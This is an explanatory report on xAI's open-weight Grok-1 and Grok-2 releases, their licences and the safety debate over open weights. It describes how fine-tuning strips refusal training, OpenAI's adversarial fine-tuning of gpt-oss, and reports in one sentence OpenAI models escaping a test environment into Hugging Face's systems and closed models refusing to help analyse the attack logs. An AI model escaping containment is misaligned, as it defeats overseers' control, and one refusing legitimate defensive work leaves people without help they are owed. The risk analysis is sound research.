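# xAI's release of Grok model weights and the debate over open-weights safety

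## What xAI released, on what terms, and what it promised

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. Its main product is Grok, a family of language models that most people meet as a chatbot on the social network X. xAI charges for much of the access to Grok, but it has twice put a version on the internet for anyone to download: Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok-2 in August 2025. At the second release Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. By early December 2026 it had not.

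SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The subsidiary became SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, and its *Terms of Service* now use the short form SpaceXSI. This report calls the company xAI because that was its name when it released both downloads.

### Weights, open weights and open source

A language model takes in text as short pieces called tokens and calculates how likely each possible next token is. It produces a reply by repeating that step. The code for this calculation can be quite short. Nearly everything the model has learned is in its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusted to improve the predictions. Someone who has both the code and the weights can run the model, but without the weights they would have to repeat the training.

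People who use Grok through X or an app have no access to the weights. They send text to xAI's servers, and xAI controls which version of the model answers, what standing instructions it receives, which filters apply, and who gets an account. Anyone who downloads the weights makes those decisions for their own copy. They can run the model offline, where xAI can't see how they use it, give it their own instructions, and examine its internal values as it runs. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples so that it behaves differently, and then share the result. xAI cannot patch or recall downloaded copies.

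Outsiders have tested and modified the released models. *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, from the Vector Institute, a Canadian research institute, describes how its engineers ran Grok-1 and benchmarked it against other leading models. The later release's download page on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, lists seven fine-tuned versions and ten compressed ones.

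Musk calls both releases "open source". In software, the term means that anyone may use, study, change and share a program and can get its human-readable source code. It fits weights awkwardly, because they are a product of training and nobody can tell from them what text the model was trained on. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, therefore sets a higher bar for AI, requiring the same four freedoms plus the code, the weights and enough information about the training data. "Open weights" is a looser term for any model whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence and whatever else is missing. Both Grok releases are open weights, but neither included its training data, which is one reason critics complained that they were not open enough.

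### Grok-1: a raw model under a free licence

xAI published Grok-1 on 17 March 2024. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), it has 314 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters work on each piece of text. xAI gives the details in the notes that accompany the code. The model has 64 layers and eight "experts", or sub-networks, and it uses two of the eight for each token. About a quarter of the weights are therefore active at any moment, roughly 79 billion by Vector Institute's count, and the model needs far less arithmetic per token than an ordinary model of the same size would. It can take in 8,192 tokens at once, perhaps 6,000 English words.

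xAI released the base model as it stood when its first round of training on text ended in October 2023. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. The released weights don't include the later training that turned Grok-1 into the chatbot on X and gave it a house style, so downloaders had to do any tuning themselves.

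Grok-1's capabilities were respectable but not close to those of the leading models. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1, the largest open source mixture-of-experts model* (2024) rated it level with GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the original ChatGPT, and noted that many open models had already reached that level.

The code in the release loads the model and runs it on a test input. xAI wrote the mixture-of-experts part in a slow, simple way so that people wouldn't need specialised software to check that the model worked. The release contained no training code and almost no information about the training data. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, pointed out that the only description was "a large amount of text data".

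xAI released both the code and the weights of Grok-1 under Apache 2.0, a standard and very permissive open-source software licence. It lets anyone use, modify, redistribute and sell the material for any purpose, including training a rival model. Anyone who redistributes it must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. xAI cannot later revoke these rights.

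### Grok-2: a finished model under xAI's own licence

The second release came on 23 August 2025. Musk announced it as "Grok 2.5", but the repository for the same download is called Grok-2. *Grok 2*, xAI's model card on Hugging Face, describes "a model trained and used at xAI in 2024".

Unlike the earlier release, Grok-2 is a post-trained model, already tuned for conversation, so anyone who loads it can talk to it straight away. The download does not include the base model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry records that the training code and any account of the data are also missing. Researchers cannot use either release to study what xAI's tuning did to a model, because that requires the same model before and after tuning.

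The larger change was in the terms. xAI wrote its own licence for Grok-2, a short document it last updated on 4 November (xAI, 2025).

Clause 2 permits users to use, copy, distribute and modify the model. Research and non-commercial use have few conditions. Commercial use is allowed "solely if" the user and all affiliated companies follow xAI's Acceptable Use Policy, which includes rules about obeying the law, not harming people or property, and respecting guardrails. xAI maintains that policy on its website, separately from the licence.

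The same clause makes the permission "revocable", and the agreement specifies no grounds or notice period for revoking it. xAI could not delete files that people had already downloaded, but a company that had built a product on Grok-2 could lose the right to sell it. Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* contrasted the license with Apache 2.0 on this point.

Clause 2 of the agreement also bars users from using Grok-2, anything derived from it, or its outputs to "train, create, or improve" any large language model or general-purpose AI model, except to fine-tune Grok-2 itself. Taken alone, this rules out distillation, the common practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. But this contradicts clause 4, under which the agreement imposes no restrictions on "any use, modification, or sharing of any outputs". A laboratory that wanted to train on text from Grok-2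 could cite clause 4, and xAI could cite clause 2. A court in Tarrant County, Texas, where the agreement sends all disputes, would have to decide which clause prevails.

The attribution requirements are stricter than Apache's. Anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must attach the licence and a copyright notice, and must "prominently display" the words "Powered by xAI".

The remaining clauses mostly protect xAI. Users are responsible for their own filters and human oversight. xAI's total liability stops at $100. Any breach ends the licence at once, and the user must then delete every copy and every derivative. The licence also ends for anyone who joins a lawsuit alleging that the model infringes copyright or patents, unless they are responding to a suit against them. A publisher that used Grok-2 and came to suspect that its books were in the training data would have to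 give up the model in order to sue. (Apache 2.0 has a milder version of this: it covers patent suits only, and the person suing loses only the patent licence.)

The November text dates from after the release, but the main terms were in place from the start. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, written when the weights appeared, reported the condition on commercial use, the training ban and the "Powered by xAI" requirement.

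### Who could run them

Permission to use a model is of limited value without the hardware to run it. The memory needed to hold each model's weights is the number of parameters times the number of bytes used to store each one.

xAI supplies the Grok-1 weights in int8 format, which uses one byte per parameter, so the 314 billion parameters take up 314 gigabytes. The download is 318 gigabytes, and Willison estimated that running the model would take about 320 gigabytes of graphics processor (GPU) memory.

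Grok-2 is somewhat smaller, with 269.5 billion parameters according to Dell's copy of xAI's *Grok 2* card. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, reports that the files use two bytes per parameter, which makes 539 gigabytes. xAI gives the size as "approximately 500 GB", probably because it is using binary gigabytes, a slightly larger unit common in computing; 539 billion bytes is about 502 of them. xAI's instructions have the user compress the weights to one byte each on loading, which halves the total to about 270 gigabytes. Split across eight GPUs, that is 34 gigabytes per GPU before counting the working memory for the conversation, so xAI requires eight GPUs with more than 40 gigabytes each.

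Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a quarter of its weights for any one token. The next token may need different experts, so all the weights have to stay in memory.

A good gaming computer has one graphics card with perhaps 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, about a tenth of what either model needs. Running Grok-1 or Grok-2 as published took a data-centre server, which limited it to companies, well-equipped university groups, and anyone willing to rent such a machine by the hour. Compressing Grok-2 to half a byte per parameter makes it somewhat less accurate but shrinks it to about 135 gigabytes, which an expensive desktop workstation can hold. Fine-tuning a model usually takes more memory than running it, because the machine has to keep track of corrections to the weights as well as the weights.

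Use of Grok-2 looks modest. Its Hugging Face page shows about 9,000 downloads in a month, and none of the site's partner hosting companies offers it as a ready-made service.

### The promises and the dates

| Model | Launched as a product | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | 17 March 2024 | about 4 months |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 23 August 2025 | about 12 months |
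| Grok 3 | February 2025 | none by early December 2026 | more than 21 months so far |

Musk made his first promise on 11 March 2024, shortly after suing OpenAI, when he wrote on X that Grok would go open source that week. xAI released the weights six days later. Grok-1 was still its current model, as the company did not announce Grok-1.5 until 29 March.

After that, xAI opened nothing for seventeen months. Futurism noted at the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025 that Grok-1 was still the only model whose weights xAI had released. At that launch, The Independent reported, Musk set out a policy of delayed release, under which xAI would publish each version's weights once its successor was fully out. It would release Grok-2 when Grok 3 was "mature and stable, which is probably within a few months". The release came six months later, after xAI had also launched Grok 4, so Grok-2 was by then two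 generations old.

When xAI released the Grok-2 weights, Musk promised to release Grok 3 too. He wrote on 23 August 2025, in a post reproduced by Dataconomy, that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months", which meant around late February 2026. Some coverage made the promise firmer than it was. Jiang wrote in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China* that Grok 3 would become open "within the next six months".

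About two weeks before that date, on 8 February 2026, someone on X asked Musk about making Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes". The reply gave no date and came with no files, so it did not fulfill the August pledge, although TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) wrote that it did.

Nine months after Musk's deadline for opening Grok 3, Grok-1 and Grok-2 are still the only Grok models with public weights. If his policy was to open Grok 3 once its successor was fully out, that condition was met long ago, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and xAI has since moved on to Grok 4.7.

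xAI did release something under Apache 2.0 in July 2026, and it is easy to confuse with a model. Grok Build is a tool that lets programmers hand coding work to an AI from the command line. Users had discovered that it could upload whole folders of their files to xAI's cloud storage, in one case including passwords and private documents. xAI disabled the uploads and, as Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, recounted, published the tool's code, some 845,000 lines of it, presumably to win back trust. The release contains no model weights. Anyone who wants to run Grok Build entirely on their own machine has to supply the model.

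## The case for the releases, and the complaint that they were not open enough

The fullest recent statement of the case for publishing weights is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that has little to do with Grok. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that policymakers in Washington then raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. On 24 July, a week after the unveiling, 25 companies and groups signed the letter, which opposes "premature restrictions" on open models.

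### The advocates' argument

Much of the letter is about economics. A startup or university that can download a strong model doesn't have to train one or pay a leading laboratory's prices for routine work. The signatories expect more competition among cloud and chip companies, as well as model developers, when many firms can adapt and host the same model. They also expect less customer lock-in, because an organisation that runs a model on its own machines keeps control of its data and doesn't lose what it has built if it falls out with a supplier.

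On security, the signatories concede that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think closed models are no safer by default, because attackers can breach them and outsiders can't detect some of their failures. If a few closed models hold most of the world's advanced capability, each is a single point of failure. With open weights, many more people can look for vulnerabilities and build safeguards, and defenders can use tools as good as the attackers'.

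They got a good example that same month, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, commercial closed models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyse the logs of the attack, so it used open models that it could run itself. The incident is strong evidence for having a capable open model available, but weaker evidence for publishing old ones.

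The signatories also cite the history of open-source software, where the usual argument is that more bugs are found when more people can read the code. That argument applies only partly to weights. A programmer who finds a flaw in open-source code can read the faulty line, fix it and share the fix. Someone who finds a flaw in Grok-2 can measure it and perhaps train it away in their own copy, but can't trace it to the training data, because xAI has not published any. And only people with access to a server full of GPUs can examine the full model.

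Many of the signatories have money at stake. Axios pointed out that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had not signed and which sell closed models, would gain most from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI then signed over the weekend. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, when the independent developer Willison (2026) wrote about it in *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic still had not signed, though in its own statement it denied ever having advocated a ban on open weights.

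Musk wrote on X that he fully supported the letter, according to 杨's report *黄仁勋首推、马斯克转发* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was not among the first 25 signatories but appears on the longer list that Microsoft later published. xAI became a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched the following Monday to win regulatory support for open models.

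SpaceX's signature is in tension with xAI's conduct. The letter defends distillation as "a widely used technique for model improvement", but the Grok-2 licence forbids training other models on Grok-2's outputs. xAI also has not released the weights of any later Grok model.

### How people received the two releases

Grok-1 got a warm welcome in March 2024. VentureBeat's *Musk's Grok AI goes open source* described "curiosity and excitement" among AI developers on X. Some immediately examined details of the architecture, such as where xAI had placed the steps that keep the numbers inside the network from growing too large. Even OpenAI employees posted about their interest. Hugging Face put up a fast download. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, thanked Musk and said the company would fine-tune the model for its search product.

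Most of the early praise for Grok-1 was for the act of releasing it. Hardly anyone had yet run the model, so on the first day people could admire only its size, its licence and the fact that a well-known company had given it away. Data Phoenix's *xAI is releasing the base model weights and network architecture of Grok-1* called the decision to release under Apache 2.0 "commendable", but warned that a parameter count is only a broad guide to how well a model performs. The analyst Rob Enderle was less impressed by the release, noting in *Musk's xAI Open Sourcing Grok-1 Adds to Transparency Debate* that there were already at least eight open-source language models.

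By August 2025, large free models were no longer new. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published R1, a much-discussed model, under the permissive MIT licence that January. Jiang presented the Grok-2 release as xAI joining a race in which China already led. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* described the release as a chance for developers to experiment with and audit the model, but gave as much space to the licence, which the AI engineer Tim Kellogg described as "custom with some anti-competitive terms".

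### How good Grok-1 was

Soon after the release, Vector Institute engineers tested Grok-1 on three of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. They tried only three because the model ran slowly. They placed five solved questions before each new one, a format that suits a base model, so Grok-1's lack of chat training was not much of a handicap.

| Model | Parameters | High school mathematics | College mathematics | Global facts |
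|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 175 billion | 24.4% | 33% | – |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 27.0% | 25% | – |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 35.6% | 40% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 38.5% | 46% | 51% |
| Grok-1 | 314 billion | 39.6% | 41% | 44% |

Vector's engineers called the results "underwhelming" for a model that needs so much hardware, and concluded that Grok-1 fell short of the best open models. The second conclusion is stronger than the data support. MMLU has 270 questions in high school mathematics and 100 in each of the other two subjects, so Grok-1 got about 192 of 470 right and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, about 201. A gap of nine questions could easily be luck. But Grok-1 was nearly seven times Mixtral's size and showed no clear advantage, which is reason enough to run Mixtral instead.

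The engineers also gave the models sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations, and had an automatic scorer rate the results for toxicity from 0 to 1. Grok-1 averaged 0.355, close to Mixtral's 0.378 and well above GPT-4's 0.222. Vector's engineers wondered whether xAI had intended this, since it advertised Grok as having "a rebellious streak". That seems unlikely, because the chatbot's personality came from later tuning, which the released weights don't contain. They also noted that such tuning often makes a model less toxic.

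### What people did with the weights

The best example of outside study is *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It examines whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts model differ from one another or are closer to copies, and compares Grok-1 with Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, a smaller Chinese model.

They first compared the experts' weights directly using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated. Mixtral's experts mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.4 against each other, and Grok-1's scored close to zero. Two experts could contain the same neurons in a different order, which would hide the resemblance, so the researchers also searched for the ordering that matched best. Grok-1's scores rose only to around 0.01.

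Then they ran text through the models. At each layer they switched on every expert, including those the model had not selected for that token, and compared their outputs. Grok-1's experts produced very similar outputs on a short test sentence, even though their weights were almost entirely dissimilar. The researchers guess that each expert is so large that it learned a bit of everything.

Researchers could not have made this comparison through the chatbot on X. xAI's notes, though sparse, also helped, because they disclosed that Grok-1 was trained from scratch. DeepSeek had disclosed the same about its model, and the experts in both models were nearly unrelated. Mixtral's experts were more similar to each other, which led Lo and colleagues to suspect that Mistral had produced them in some other way.

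Much of the other work on Grok-1 aimed to make it easier to run. xAI had written its code in JAX, a framework that fewer developers know than PyTorch. HPC-AI Tech's *314 Billion Parameter Grok-1 Inference Accelerated by 3.8x* announced a PyTorch version and reported a large gain in speed on a server with eight GPUs. *Hands-on Training and Inference with Grok 300B*, from the makers of the fine-tuning toolkit SWIFT, showed that people could also adapt the model. The SWIFT team trained a small set of add-on weights, leaving the original ones unchanged, in about four hours and with less than 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. They then had to patch another software library before the result would run. Dell Technologies' *Running Grok-1 on JAX with Multiple GPUs* (2024) used the model to demonstrate a server with AMD chips.

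The releases drew respectable public interest. Grok-1 reached the top of GitHub's list of trending projects, according to HPC-AI Tech, and xAI's *grok-1* page on Hugging Face collected about 2,290 likes, though likes are weak evidence of use. A volunteer, Arki05, made a compressed version that was easier to run than the original, and it had about 3,780 downloads when Hugging Face's counter was last captured. For Grok-2, besides the few fine-tuned and compressed versions, xAI's download page lists one merge with another model and seven small demonstration apps. It also shows 92 requests for a hosting company to offer the model, so some people would like to use Grok-2 but can't or won't run it themselves.

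The weights were useful, mostly to researchers and to engineers who wanted a very large model to practise on. The evidence that they increased competition is much weaker.

### The complaint from the open-source side

People who favour open models had their own objections to what xAI published. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project with Dutch public funding, records item by item what developers have made available for each AI model, and its entry for Grok 2 is mostly blank.

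| Item | What the index records for Grok 2 |
|---|---|
| Weights of the finished model | Available on Hugging Face |
| Weights of the base model | None |
| Data for the base model | No information |
| Data for the finished model | No information |
| Training code | None found |
| Documentation of the code | None, as there is no code |
| Hardware architecture | No information |
| Preprint | None |
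| Peer-reviewed paper | None |
| Model card | Usage instructions only |
| Datasheet (a description of the training data) | None |
| Licence | Not one that the Open Source Initiative recognises |

That is one clear yes out of twelve, plus a partial yes for the model card. A simple count is a little harsh, since the weights are by far the most expensive item to produce and a peer-reviewed paper is a lot to ask of a company. xAI's silence about its training data is harder to excuse. When Grok-1 came out, VentureBeat supposed that xAI had trained it on people's posts on X. Outsiders still can't check that from anything xAI released, and X's users might want to know whether their posts were used.

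Critics also object to the Grok-2 licence. Grok-1's licence would have passed the index's test, so xAI became less open in this respect between the two releases, while Musk went on calling both open source. Critics call this kind of labelling "openwashing", which means taking credit for openness while keeping most of a system closed. Meta has faced the same charge over its Llama models, whose licence also rules out some uses. Tech Newsday thought the Grok-2 terms undercut Musk's attacks on OpenAI for being closed.

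Releasing models late also undermines some of the advocates' aims more than others. A researcher studying how a model's experts divide up their work can learn a good deal from a two-year-old model. But that model is of little use to a company hoping to undercut today's leading products, or to a security team facing attackers who have a newer model.

xAI's defenders have a reasonable reply, which is that an old model with strings attached is still more than its closed rivals publish. Anthropic sells access to Claude and keeps the weights. OpenAI has released open-weight models, the gpt-oss series, but it built those for release and kept the models behind ChatGPT to itself. Grok-2 is a former flagship that xAI put in front of the public in 2024. Anyone who wants to examine a commercial chatbot after the fact, with no company watching or limiting the tests, has few others to choose from.

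The reply works as a comparison with closed companies, but it is a weaker defense of calling the releases "open source", a term that invites comparison with developers who publish more. In September 2025, a month after the Grok-2 release, a Swiss consortium published the weights, data and code for Apertus. Nvidia also discloses much more about its Nemotron models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gives them 83% on its openness index, compared with less than 50% for most leading Chinese open-weight models.

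### Grok-2 beside the open models of 2026

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has argued for openness all year. In July he argued in Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI*, that the industry's future depends on competition rather than consolidation. In November he appealed to Musk to open Grok fully. Delangue has a commercial interest in openness, since his company's business is built around open models. Based on the European index's list, opening Grok fully would mean adding the base weights, the training code, an account of the data and a standard licence. It would presumably also require releasing a current model.

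The need for a current open-weights Grok model is clear from what other developers now release. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a paper on AI benchmarks, lists Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 as closed and many DeepSeek and Alibaba models as open. The largest DeepSeek model it lists, V4-Pro from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about six times as many as Grok-2. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about ten times as many as Grok-2.

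A smaller DeepSeek model, V4-Flash, is a closer comparison. It also dates from April 2026 and has 284 billion parameters to Grok-2's 269.5 billion, so the two need similar amounts of memory at the same precision. V4-Flash needs much less computation, because it uses only 13 billion parameters for each token, while even Grok-1 used about 79 billion. It is also trained to reason through a problem at length before answering, an ability xAI introduced only with Grok 3. Chinese developers generally publish under short permissive licences such as MIT or Apache, while xAI can revoke permission to use Grok-2. A company that could run either model would have little reason to choose Grok-2 unless it wanted to study Grok.

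## The safety case against the releases, and how much risk they added

The main safety defence of xAI's releases is that someone looking for a free model to misuse in 2026 would have little reason to pick Grok-2. This is a good defence, but critics of open weights object to what a developer gives up by publishing them, and that objection applies whether or not the model is the best available.

### What a developer gives up

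A company that hosts its own model can change it when something goes wrong. Outlook Business noted in its report on the Grok-2 release that earlier versions of Grok had produced hateful and conspiratorial output and that xAI had responded with fixes. Those fixes reached every user because they were all connecting to xAI's servers. If somebody discovers a dangerous ability in Grok-2, xAI can take down the download page, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) add in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that people can keep sharing copies whatever the developer wants.

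The developer also can't see what people do with the model. A hosting company knows which models its customers run and might agree to watch for abuse, but nobody monitors a model running on a private server. Licence terms don't help much. xAI's Acceptable Use Policy may restrain a company with a legal department, but as Kapoor and colleagues note, malicious users can easily ignore such restrictions.

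Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, where further training can undo it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this to one of the company's own models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they report that its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero while its scores on hard science questions held up. Critics conclude that anyone judging whether to publish a model should assume it won't refuse any request.

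xAI published only the raw base model of Grok-1, which had no refusals to remove. This was less reckless than it sounds, because a base model is awkward to use, and someone with the skill to turn it into a compliant chatbot could also strip the refusals from a finished chatbot. Meta and Mistral had already published base versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral.

### What critics said about Grok

Safety criticism of these two releases in particular is hard to find. The clearest example comes from a journalist, Lavoipierre (2024), who wrote in *Elon Musk Shared the Recipe for His 'Anti-Woke' Chatbot Grok*, for Australia's ABC News the day after the Grok-1 release, that Musk had "taken even fewer precautions than Meta". Meta had required people to apply for access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, but the model leaked within days. Lavoipierre also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks,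 who thinks open models are ripe for exploitation, but he had said so about open models generally, before Grok-1 came out.

Lavoipierre's main concern was what outsiders would build from Grok-1, more than what the model itself could do. That was a reasonable worry at the time, but outsiders mostly made the model faster, smaller or easier to run.

In *xAI releases Grok base model*, a short thread on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, commenters discussed xAI's competence more than any danger. One thought it "pretty wild" to release a model straight after its first round of training. Another thought the model was much larger than its performance would suggest, and a third guessed that xAI had built it as practice for something bigger.

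Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly newsletter on AI, firmly opposes open weights. *AI #55*, from March 2024, has a section headed "Open Model Weights are Unsafe and Nothing Can Fix This", and *AI #125*, from July 2025, says that nobody should release an open model lightly. Both express his general position and do not assess Grok specifically.

xAI drew much sharper criticism in 2025 for its safety policy. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the policy reduced risk very little and suggested a company not thinking seriously about catastrophe. That complaint concerns how xAI handles all its models, but it turns out to matter for the weights too.

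### The marginal-risk reply

Kapoor and colleagues published their paper three weeks before the Grok-1 release, and it remains the standard reply to the critics. They accept that publication is irreversible and that nobody can monitor the copies. They ask how much marginal risk a release adds, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with search engines, existing software and closed models. By this measure, a model adds no risk when it explains something already on Wikipedia.

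They set out six steps for answering the question:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that harm happens already, without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

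They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six had not shown an increase in risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for software that searches automatically for security holes, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these far easier to produce, victims had already suffered, and guardrails on open models were easy to get around. Both Grok releases are language models that produce text, so they couldn't add much to this misuse, which had the clearest evidence behind it in 2024.

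Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative. The paper's method is still sound, and they acknowledge its limits. It covers only known threats, and it can't by itself settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks. The method also tends to favour release when evidence is scarce, because critics must demonstrate extra harm and may only be able to do so after the release, when nobody can withdraw the model.

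### Applying it to Grok-1, Grok-2 and Grok 3

The added risk is easiest to judge for Grok-1. When xAI released it in March 2024, it performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 and had no clear advantage over Mixtral, which was already public and needed a fraction of the hardware. It is hard to name a harmful task that Grok-1 made possible for the first time.

Grok-2 was a much stronger model, so the date of its release matters more. According to Alpha Insights' *Thoughts on Grok 2.5* (2025), a blog post written two days after the weights were released, Grok-2 scored 56.0% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against 59.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024. Grok-2 scored slightly lower than Sonnet on a coding test and higher on a mathematics test. If xAI had published the weights at launch in August 2024, it would have released a model close to the best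 closed models of the time, and the critics would have had a serious case.

xAI waited a year. By then DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had all published strong models, and OpenAI had released gpt-oss earlier the same month. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* described Grok-2 as "not a very powerful AI model" and put Chinese developers at the front of the open field. The added risk was therefore probably very small. "Probably" is needed because the comparison rests on general ability. A model can be mediocre overall and unusually knowledgeable about one dangerous subject, and testing is the way to find out.

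Releasing Grok 3 would have been a bigger step. It was the first Grok trained to reason at length before answering, and if xAI had released its weights at launch in February 2025, it would have been among the strongest open models. By Musk's deadline a year later, the open models already included gpt-oss and its Chinese rivals, and as of December 2026 they also include Kimi K3. On the marginal-risk argument, xAI could keep its promise to release Grok 3 now and add almost nothing to what an attacker can already download.

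### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The complaint about process is separate from the complaint about harm, because a company can publish a harmless model without having checked that it was harmless. OpenAI's release, weeks before Grok-2's, provides an example of such a check.

Developers of open models had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests, which measures the model as released, not as an attacker might alter it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI instead tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. They assumed an adversary with expert staff and perhaps several million dollars to spend on computing, who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They called this malicious fine-tuning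 and did not release the resulting models.

The extra training helped a good deal in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and got better at using a web browser. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model roughly matched o3 and beat DeepSeek's R1 by about three to five points.

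The training barely improved the model's hacking ability. The researchers trained it on 264 competition-style security puzzles, and its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where a model has to carry out many steps in sequence, every model they tested scored zero without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the findings and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High threshold in either area even after this training. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well.

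The study has weaknesses, most of which Wallace and colleagues point out. They gave the malicious training only to their own model, gpt-oss, so they underestimated what its open rivals could do with the same training. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is an error on the side of caution. But the study may also have understated the risk, because most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work and a determined attacker might find better data or tools. OpenAI was also judging its own product, though outsiders can read and dispute its methods.

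### What xAI tested, and what its policy covers

xAI published nothing comparable with Grok-2, whose model card contains only usage instructions. AI Lab Watch described a card that xAI issued in August 2025, alongside its new safety policy, as the company's first. By then Grok-2 was a year old. xAI may have tested the model privately, but it gave the public no results on which to judge the release.

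xAI wrote the first draft of its safety policy, the *Risk Management Framework*, in February 2025, days after launching Grok 3. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", which excluded Grok-2 and Grok 3. Read literally, it also excluded Grok 4, because xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of December 2025 dates the start of that model's training to about September 2024.

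The finished *Risk Management Framework* is dated 20 August 2025, three days before the Grok-2 release. It covers the "development, deployment, and release" of models such as Grok but has no rule on when xAI may publish weights. Nearly all its protections depend on xAI running the model.

| Protection in the August 2025 framework | What happens to it when the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Included in the weights, but further training can remove it |
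| Standing instructions to refuse | Whoever runs the copy writes the instructions |
| Filters on questions and answers | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to have any |
| Watching how people use Grok on X | xAI can't see private use |
| Closing the accounts of dangerous users | Users don't need an account |
| Shutting the system down in an emergency | xAI can shut down only its own servers |

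The framework's main numerical test has the same problem. Before deploying a system, xAI requires that it answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That target is sensible for a chatbot behind filters, but if anyone can retrain the model, the test measures the safeguards an attacker would remove first. Wallace and colleagues set out to avoid this flaw. The February draft had at least listed "circuit breakers", a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce something hazardous, but the August version dropped them. Circuit breakers would have been released with the weights, though attackers might have found ways to remove them too.

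xAI has since revised the policy twice. The December 2025 version says more about protecting weights from theft, through encryption and monitoring, but still has no rule on giving them away. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* of June 2026 comes closest. It says xAI will release a model only if the risks are acceptable, and will choose its precautions by "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". It also mentions monitoring software repositories and taking reports from people who modify its models, both of which would be useful after an open release. But it sets no test for publishing weights and doesn't require xAI to examine what a model could do after hostile retraining. It also requires that risks "are and will remain acceptable", a hard promise to keep for a model xAI can't take back.

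The complaint about xAI's process is therefore better founded than the complaint about harm. xAI could have checked whether Grok-2 added as little risk as assumed by removing its refusals and comparing it with the open models of August 2025 on the dangerous subjects. The comparison would have filled only a few pages and would not have cost millions.

### Whether a year's delay still helps

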